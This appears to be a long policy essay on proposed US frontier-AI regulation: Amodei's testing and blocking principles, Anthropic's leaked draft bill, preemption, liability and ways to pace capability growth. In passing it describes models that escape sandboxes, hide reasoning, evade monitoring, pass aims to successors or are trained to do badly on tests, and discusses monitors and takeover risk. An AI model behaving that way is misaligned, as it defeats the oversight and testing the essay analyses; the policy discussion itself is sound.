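The proposals on testing, blocking, and state law are the least original parts of the November essay. Amodei had already asked for testing and blocking in June. In October, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic's staff had written to turn those ideas into legal clauses. The bill was much weaker than what Amodei asked for six weeks later.

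### The first two principles

Under the first principle, a company would have to complete a risk assessment every time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and disclose any "serious incidents" the model caused. Amodei wants key sensitive information to go to independent evaluators, regulators or both instead of the public, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

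The second principle would require frontier models to be tested by government agencies or government-licensed private organisations. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other major risks to national security. If a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block the company from releasing it commercially, training it or using it internally. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

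### One model from training to release

A hypothetical company is about to train a frontier model called Heron. Amodei's outline leaves most details to Congress, so parts of this example are guesses about how a statute would work.

Heron does not exist when training starts, so the first risk assessment has to be a forecast. The company can estimate how good Heron will be at biology or hacking by extrapolating from smaller models. It can also report what it already knows, such as how well it guards the computers that will hold the weights. Suppose the company expects Heron to be able to break into most corporate networks, and an inspection finds those computers poorly protected. The government could then forbid the training run until the company had fixed its security. This is the most drastic power in the proposal, and the government would have to use it when the evidence is weakest, because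 Heron could not yet be tested.

When training ends, the company wants its staff to use Heron, so it has to make a second assessment, this time with a trained model to test. Testers might check whether Heron can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, attack a network unaided, or try to evade monitoring. The legal waiting period would presumably run at the same time, so the testers would have at least 60 days before Heron could help build its successor.

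The sensible kind of block depends on the test results. If Heron gives dangerous answers about biology and the misuse classifiers miss too many of them, the danger comes mostly from customers, so the government could block the release and let the company's staff keep using the model. If Heron escapes from its sandbox or hides its reasoning, keeping it inside the company does not help much, and the government would need to restrict internal use as well. A law that applied only at release would not cover the second danger, which unreleased OpenAI agents demonstrated in July.

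If the problem were the classifiers, the agency would tell the company what it had found, hear its reply and publish its decision with reasons. The company could presumably challenge that decision in court. It would improve the classifiers and submit Heron again. If one of Heron's agents broke into another firm's servers in the meantime, the company would have to disclose the incident but could restrict the technical details to evaluators or regulators.

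A statute would also have to deal with tests that run late. In June, OpenAI published a rival framework centered on a mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model under that framework, and that a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

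Amodei's proposal includes the power to block models, which OpenAI's lacked, but it faces the same shortage of testers. An understaffed agency would have to let Heron through untested if testing had a deadline, and could hold it back for months without finding anything wrong if there were no deadline. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing.

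### What SB 53 and the June essay already contained

California passed SB 53 in 2025 with Anthropic's support. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency legislation. He says such laws should require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report critical incidents. A law that required only transparency would not stop the company from releasing Heron after an alarming test, as long as it had disclosed the result.

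In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought it was too early to go further because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and an early law might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. By June 2026 he had changed his mind, largely because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models are a serious threat to cybersecurity. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

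The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published alongside the essay, gives the details. It applies to developers whose models take more than 10^25 calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It names four areas of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, report critical incidents within 15 days, and give an independent evaluator access to their best models.

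This already went much further than federal policy. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that President Trump's executive order of 2 June only encouraged companies to share models with government auditors a month before release.

The November essay therefore makes two fairly narrow changes. One is to the timing of risk assessments. With reports every six months, a company could train a model and use it internally between reports. The June framework already called for reports to cover "substantially riskier" models in internal use, so Amodei had not overlooked the problem, but the November essay ties the assessment to the moment when the risk begins.

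The November essay also expands what the government can block. The June proposals covered deployment, which might include a company's internal use of a model. In November, Amodei named internal use and added training. He had left room for this in June, when he wrote that AI might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft and need stricter rules. But he also warned then against getting ahead of the evidence, and the power to stop a training run based on a forecast is somewhat in tension with that warning.

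### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework and called them sensible policies that Congress should act on.

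Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

Under this bill, Heron's developer could instead choose and pay an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell Commerce. Read literally, the bill would let an evaluator who noticed the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment wait until the end to report it.

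Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend it. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

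Anthropic took the figures of $1 billion and 50 people from California law. The June framework used California's definition of catastrophic risk to determine which dangers companies must assess and report, while the draft used the figures to limit when the government could act. Too high a threshold in a reporting law leaves some dangers unreported, but in a blocking law it prevents the government from stopping some dangerous models. If testers had found that Heron was likely to cause $600 million of damage to hospitals within a month, the draft would have given Commerce no grounds to stop it.

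The word "imminent" could be an even bigger obstacle than the figures. The botnet that Amodei feared in September could do far more than $1 billion of damage, but a judge might not call a danger at least six months away imminent. Politico noted that none of the summer's reported hacking incidents appeared to have caused deaths or damage on the scale the draft required. The test concerned future harm, so this doesn't prove that those models fell outside it, but Commerce would have had a hard time showing that they met it.

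Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. Over the summer, the administration had imposed export controls that shut down two of the company's most advanced models, after what Politico described as a whirlwind series of phone calls with its executives. But involving a judge does not require such a high threshold, because a judge can check that officials have evidence and treat all companies alike, whether the law sets the limit at $1 billion or $100 million.

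### The comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with a bill already before the House. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI bill that overrode state laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to work with him, partly because of the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities. Their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Even then, a safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

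In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would mainly require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier requirements for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also let the government stop the deployment of risky models.

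Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was weaker mainly because its evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet, and because its procedure made a model much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. On evaluators, the draft fell short of Anthropic's own June framework, which warned against "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best of them to companies at random.

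*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft made Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, "viscerally angry", in his words. Calvin noted that the draft required the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but did not mention the harm of leaving it in use. He also argued that the bill would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is now, because state legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk. If he is right, passing nothing would have been better than passing this clause. How much harm the clause would have done depends on whether a state court would ever have issued such an order.

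The draft would also have been hard to correct later. Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. This is a strange choice for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks full RSI might arrive next year.

Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and says it dealt with containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did. Both bills would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and their treatment of state law differed mainly in the clause on suspending models. Critics who preferred the FRONTIER Act therefore had a stronger case on evaluators and blocking than on preemption in general.

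### Anthropic's reply and Amodei's

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. The ideas in the September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether it could put them into legal language.

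He promised to revise the wording on preemption, which he called "not precise enough", to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. He was open to changing the risk thresholds but more guarded about the power to block models. He wanted courts to apply "a meaningful standard", though not one so demanding that the government could never use the power. He also said that the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. This is hard to reconcile with the clause Politico quoted, which barred every other agency from suspending a model.

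Cimino compared the court procedure with how the law handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down before arguing about it.

The June framework had a similar option, which let the agency impose a temporary remedy in an imminent catastrophe. The remedy would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This seems a fair compromise, because a company whose model turned out to be safe would lose some weeks of sales, while leaving a dangerous model running as lawyers prepared a case would do much more harm.

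Amodei gave his own account of the legislative text on 7 December, a week after his second essay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team went further than he intended and wrote a complete document. He said that its wording on preemption was too broad, that he had not read it, and that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

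The lobbyists' draft was the most concrete statement so far of the law Anthropic wanted. Amodei may not have read it, but the offices that received it had good reason to treat it as the company's position, particularly after a spokesperson defended it. The specific fault Amodei reportedly admitted was that the preemption clause was too broad. The $1 billion threshold and the self-certifying evaluators would have mattered more for a model like Heron. His November principles depart from both, though he does not mention the draft's terms.

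| Question | June framework | Leaked draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| When may the government block a model? | Several options, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk or a failure to complete the required evaluations | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | An "unacceptable risk to the public", with no figure |
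| What may it block? | Deployment, and access to models already deployed | Release or use | Release, internal deployment and training |
| Who decides? | An agency, possibly only through the courts | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Who tests? | Qualified independent evaluators, perhaps with licences | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
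| What happens to state law? | A rigorous federal law may replace it in specific areas | Federal law replaces state rules on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reports; states may not suspend models over catastrophic risk | Federal law is mainly a floor; states may go further in most areas |
| Does compliance protect a company from lawsuits? | No | No; state liability law stays in force | No |

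The November essay's blocking standard is broader than the draft's, but vaguer. Officials could act on a risk of $600 million, or on a danger still a year away. They could also call a model unacceptable because they disliked the company that made it. Amodei's proposed administrative process is meant to prevent this, so its details matter as much as the standard. The June framework has some useful safeguards, such as requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike and providing an expedited appeal to the courts.

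### Federal law as a floor

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Suppose Congress requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and California wants reports within three. If the federal rule is a floor, companies in California must meet the three-day limit. If it is also a ceiling, California cannot require reports sooner than 15 days.

In the November passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He recalls publicly fighting a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation without putting any federal law in its place.

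Anthropic's position in June left the states less power. The company asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic's framework would have let such a law preempt state rules on catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and related reporting, which are the main subjects of frontier safety law. In November, Amodei started from the view that states may add to federal law and treated preemption as the exception. This is a change from June and a bigger one from the leaked draft, although he said a week later that Anthropic's position had stayed the same.

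The words "in most areas" allow for exceptions, which Amodei doesn't list in that passage. If testing were one of them, California could not run its own tests on Heron, no matter how poor the federal tests were.

There are reasonable arguments for a single national rule. Fifty states could demand fifty different sets of tests, which the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid. Cimino pointed out that Congress already overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and argued that overriding state AI laws is worthwhile if the national standard is stronger than what the states could achieve separately. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere.

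Mowshowitz would accept preemption on everyday matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but only the narrowest kind for frontier models. This is nearly the reverse of the draft, which left state child-safety laws in place and overrode state laws on frontier AI. His position is stronger for now, because the frontier rules would apply to a handful of very rich companies, which can usually satisfy every state by meeting the strictest state's standard. The burden would become serious only if states made contradictory demands.

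### Liability for harm

Amodei also wants no change to tort law, the rules under which people can sue whoever injures them. He thinks AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, and that complying with AI regulation should not by itself protect them from liability. If Heron passed every test but its developer then ignored reports that customers were using it to attack hospitals, the hospitals could still sue.

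This is the most consistent part of Anthropic's policy. The June framework ruled out any immunity or safe harbour for companies that comply, and Cimino said the draft preserved state liability law. The draft's other clauses would still have weakened state courts, since a California judge might have been able to award the hospitals damages but not to suspend Heron over catastrophic risk.

Amodei disagrees with people who argue that liability alone would make AI companies careful enough. Lawsuits mostly come after the harm. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster costing many times its value. Mowshowitz agrees that the law needs both regulation and liability.

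### Karpf's objection

Five days after the September essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked the more basic question of whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that regulation can change those incentives, but he argued that Amodei in particular should not set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Even supposing that Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf thought it was a reason to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

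In November, Amodei conceded the main point, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because the public would be at risk if even one company defected. That reason might not satisfy Karpf, who was worried not just about a rogue competitor, as Amodei was, but also about the company in the lead. A law binds both, unless the leading company has shaped it to suit itself.

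The leaked draft is the best evidence for Karpf's side. When Anthropic's staff turned general principles into clauses, they protected developers from the government more carefully than they protected the public from developers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that there needs to be "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Congress will need independent experts to draft the clauses, because a lawmaker could adopt all five of Amodei's principles and still produce a bill like October's.

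Critics also suspect that strict rules would hurt Anthropic's smaller rivals. According to EconoTimes, David Sacks has warned of higher burdens on small companies and independent developers, and some social media users fear for open-source AI. The June framework would largely avoid this by exempting developers with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending. A large company that gives its models away would still have to comply, but its models can be as dangerous as Anthropic's.

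### A Democratic Congress and a Republican veto

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were working on a safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

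That bill soon met resistance. Bot Mutiny reports that Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to proposing their bill but disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The headline gives no details of the disagreements. If the report is accurate, Anthropic helped delay the bill most likely to pass while publicly asking for a strong law.

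Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said that AI will be a top priority. House Democrats have been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Such a committee could be useful even if no bill passes, because a congressional subpoena is much harder to refuse than the British committee's request for Anthropic's full risk report, which the company turned down.

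President Trump can veto any bill the Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need many Republicans. Cohen expects the administration to veto any AI regulation and thinks a bipartisan bill is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful. She told Stanton that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI, and that Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might be willing to cooperate. The FRONTIER Act already has Republican sponsors.

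Trump does want Congress to pass a law that supersedes state rules on AI. A deal could exchange this preemption for mandatory testing. But Democrats have rejected some preemption proposals for fear of weakening the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Amodei now says that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further. Trump would therefore have less reason to sign a bill that followed Amodei's November principles more closely.

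If Congress and the president cannot agree, the states keep all their powers, as Anthropic has said they should when there is no strong federal law. Hashim wrote in October that stronger state laws were imminent, and Amodei says he will personally lobby state governments as well as Washington in the coming months. The states may therefore require tests of frontier models before Congress does. But if a company moves a training run elsewhere, no state can inspect it as easily as the federal government could.

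## Limits on how fast capabilities may grow

Tests, evaluators and waiting periods can slow a company down, but they don't set a limit on how capable its models may become. In September Amodei left setting such limits mostly to the companies. In the second step of his plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), held a similar view. Six days before the essay, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the same week that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the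 race on their own. An agreement among them might be illegal, though it seems the natural solution.

### Antitrust law

Amodei conceded that some useful coordination would be "legally challenging". In the United States the main obstacle is antitrust law, which keeps competitors from making deals at their customers' expense. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict with rivals who agree to produce less.

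Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed not to release any model above a certain capability before July. To customers, this would look much like a cartel, because they would wait longer for better models while each company could keep charging for its old one without fear of a rival launching something stronger.

A good motive might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that an industry cannot defend such a rule by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, because only Congress can make that exception. The Justice Department has also sued over an alleged agreement to slow a technology. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of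 jointly holding back pollution controls, and they settled.

A company can still legally decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining, and rivals may lobby together for a law. Shared safety tests carry much less legal risk than shared launch dates. The Justice Department can also say in advance that it does not intend to challenge an agreement, but that would not stop private lawsuits, so a cautious company would want an exemption from Congress.

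A law that sets the limit itself avoids most of the problem, because companies that must all obey the same rule don't need to agree on one. Amodei's plan moved in this direction. In September, the second step was for the companies to coordinate. When he restated it in November, he had "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI". His fifth principle for US law would put the limit in a statute.

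### How specific the fifth principle is

In the wording that Lifland quotes, the principle would stop companies from training or using models above "certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match. It does not specify which capabilities count, how to measure them, how high the thresholds are, or how much safety would have to improve for a given gain in capability. By comparison, the waiting period came with a figure of 60 to 90 days.

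Anthropic, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework, already promise stronger safeguards for more capable models. In September Pachocki wanted to turn such promises into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. The two companies therefore agree that safety should determine how far a developer may go, but they disagree about what to measure.

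On the day of Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete metric. The table compares three possible metrics. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how well a model predicts text.

| | Thresholds tied to proof of safety | Research compute caps | Perplexity limits |
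|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The model's capabilities and the evidence that it is safe | The share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research | How well the model predicts unseen text after pretraining |
| Who measures it | Outside risk assessors or a government agency | An independent auditor who checks the company's disclosures | So far, each developer on its own data |
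| How to game it | Press for lenient assessors; train the model to do badly on tests | Label capability research as safety work; have outside firms generate training data | Make the pretrained model look worse than it is; get the gains from later training |
| What happens at the limit | The company improves its safeguards or holds the model back | Research continues with less computing power | Developers wait until monitoring reaches an agreed milestone |

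### Pacing by proof of safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In August, Lifland and colleagues described how a government could use safety cases to regulate AI companies. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit, such as 1% a month.

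A 1% monthly limit on the risk of disaster would still allow a combined risk of about 42% if three companies each ran at the limit for 18 months. The proposal allows this much risk based on an assumed 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed and a guess that regulation could lower that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

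Such a rule rewards whatever makes AI safer. If a company caught its model trying to pass its own aims on to a successor, the company would have to withdraw the model or control it better, and working more slowly might not be enough. A company could also meet the limit by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. The rule would constrain companies most late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and extra time is most valuable.

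A threshold tied to safety fits Amodei's view of pacing. He rejects a halt because he values AI's benefits, thinks developers can build it safely, and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Such a threshold would let a company with good safeguards keep going, whereas a compute cap would slow that company as much as it would slow a careless rival.

In August, the AI Futures Project called a well-run version of safety-case pacing the ideal, but it now thinks the method is wrong for the present. Lifland cites *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* and objects that contested judgement calls seem unavoidable "given the current state of the science of risk assessment".

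A company could pass or fail depending on who assesses it. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, so the company fails. If the third assessor loses the job, the average falls to 0.3% and the company passes, though its models haven't changed. Companies would have good reason to press for more lenient assessors, and a government could use harsher ones to punish a company it disliked. The objection is stronger because METR doubts that Anthropic's current methods would reliably detect a high risk.

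Zach Stein-Perlman also argues, in a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), that blocking a model would create a software overhang like the one Lifland expects from Anthropic's training delay, because the research behind the model would continue. He doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, a block would either last indefinitely or end on weak evidence.

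### Research compute caps

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the research itself. In Dean and Larsen's plan, each company regularly discloses how it uses its computing power, and an independent auditor verifies the figures. The government then makes the company move some of that power out of capability research.

Their example company starts by using 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for serving customers. After the change, capability research gets 19%, serving customers gets 51%, and other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Under the square-root rule in Cotra's model of research, that cut in computing power for experiments would slow algorithmic progress to about 55% of its former pace. The real slowdown could be greater, because AI agents that do research run on the same chips.

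An auditor would find it much easier to count chips than to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The cap also applies equally to every company, so a government can't easily turn it against one of them. And the cap would leave a smaller overhang than a ban on new models would.

As with the waiting period, the hard part is deciding which research counts as safety work. The August proposal's answer was to make companies publish most of the code and results from their safety allowance. A company that used the allowance for capability research would then pay for all of it and share the benefits with every competitor. But if companies had to publish too much, they would keep their best algorithms out of the safety experiments for fear of leaks.

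A company could also sell computing power to an outside firm, have that firm use it to generate training data, and then buy the data. This would officially count as serving a customer. The August proposal would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

The main weakness of a fixed cap is its timing. Lifland and colleagues expected most of the delay to come early, at fairly low levels of capability, but they would prefer to slow the later stages. A government could tighten the cap as models improve, but then it would again have to measure capability. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests a related rule that would apply only if companies passed set thresholds in automating research. Those companies would then get incentives to move resources into other work, such as serving customers.

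It is also unclear how much computing power new ideas require. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. He concluded that compute caps alone would probably not be enough. A cap on a company's total compute would limit how many experiments it could run, but an experiment that needs little compute could still succeed.

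Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, raises a different doubt, using an economic model to ask whether extra computing power for safety should come from capability research or from customers. In his baseline case, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. The result depends on assumptions about how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody knows. Still, it suggests that a cap that mainly moves chips to customers may miss much of the possible benefit.

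Anthropic has given a reason to distrust a simpler limit, a cap on the computing power used to train a single model. Co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that figure to define a frontier model, so some of the most capable models may fall below the line. This is not a good argument against research caps, because Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, according to a Chinese news report (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

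### OpenAI's limits and the meaning of perplexity

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as alignment improves and people's capabilities grow. Altman and Brockman think a limit would be necessary even for perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

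The suggested yardstick is perplexity, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it eight days earlier. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity shows how badly the actual text surprised it:

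perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × [log *p*(1) + log *p*(2) + … + log *p*(*N*)] )

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p*(1), *p*(2), … are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually appeared. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

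Researchers usually quote the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is about 1.39 in the example. OpenAI measures its models on unseen code from its own codebase. 机器之心 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732.

In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

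That range may not be far off. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the older rate, OpenAI would take between one and a half and two and a half years to get from 0.732 to between 0.70 and 0.68. At the newer rate, it would reach 0.70 in about ten weeks and 0.68 in four months, so developers who want a limit at the top of the range would have only weeks to agree on it.

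Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, and it doesn't top out as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it early, before the reinforcement learning stage. But OpenAI wants limits relative to people, and perplexity has no obvious connection to human ability. Pachocki admits he doesn't know what a model at 0.69 could do.

Companies also cannot compare their scores directly. Suppose a second model gives the three-token text the same total probability, 1/64, but splits it into six tokens. Its perplexity is then the sixth root of 64, which is 2. The two models predict the text equally well, yet the second looks much closer to a limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models would look closer in this way because they use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was easy, and they seem to be right, since companies could divide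 by the number of characters instead of tokens. Companies would also need to use the same test text.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praising OpenAI for publishing its figures and releasing Anthropic's in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 takes from his post. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which higher is better. The two companies measure loss in different units, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

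| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
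| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In the last row, Anthropic's private November model scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. Kaplan confirms that the November model is the strongest in use inside the company.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, a limit of 0.240 would have stopped Anthropic's August model but not its slightly more capable Opus 5.5. Kaplan concludes, in a sentence Faisal quotes, that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

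Longer trends support him. The best score on the public Epoch index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, while OpenAI's loss was barely moving. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all the progress in between. Pachocki also asked for other measurements, so this objection defeats a limit on perplexity alone, not his whole proposal.

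Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. They normally try to lower the loss, but a limit would give them a reason to raise it. A developer could change how it winds down pretraining, add a second training goal, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Any of these could make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse, so the developer would lose almost no business. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a weaker product or lying.

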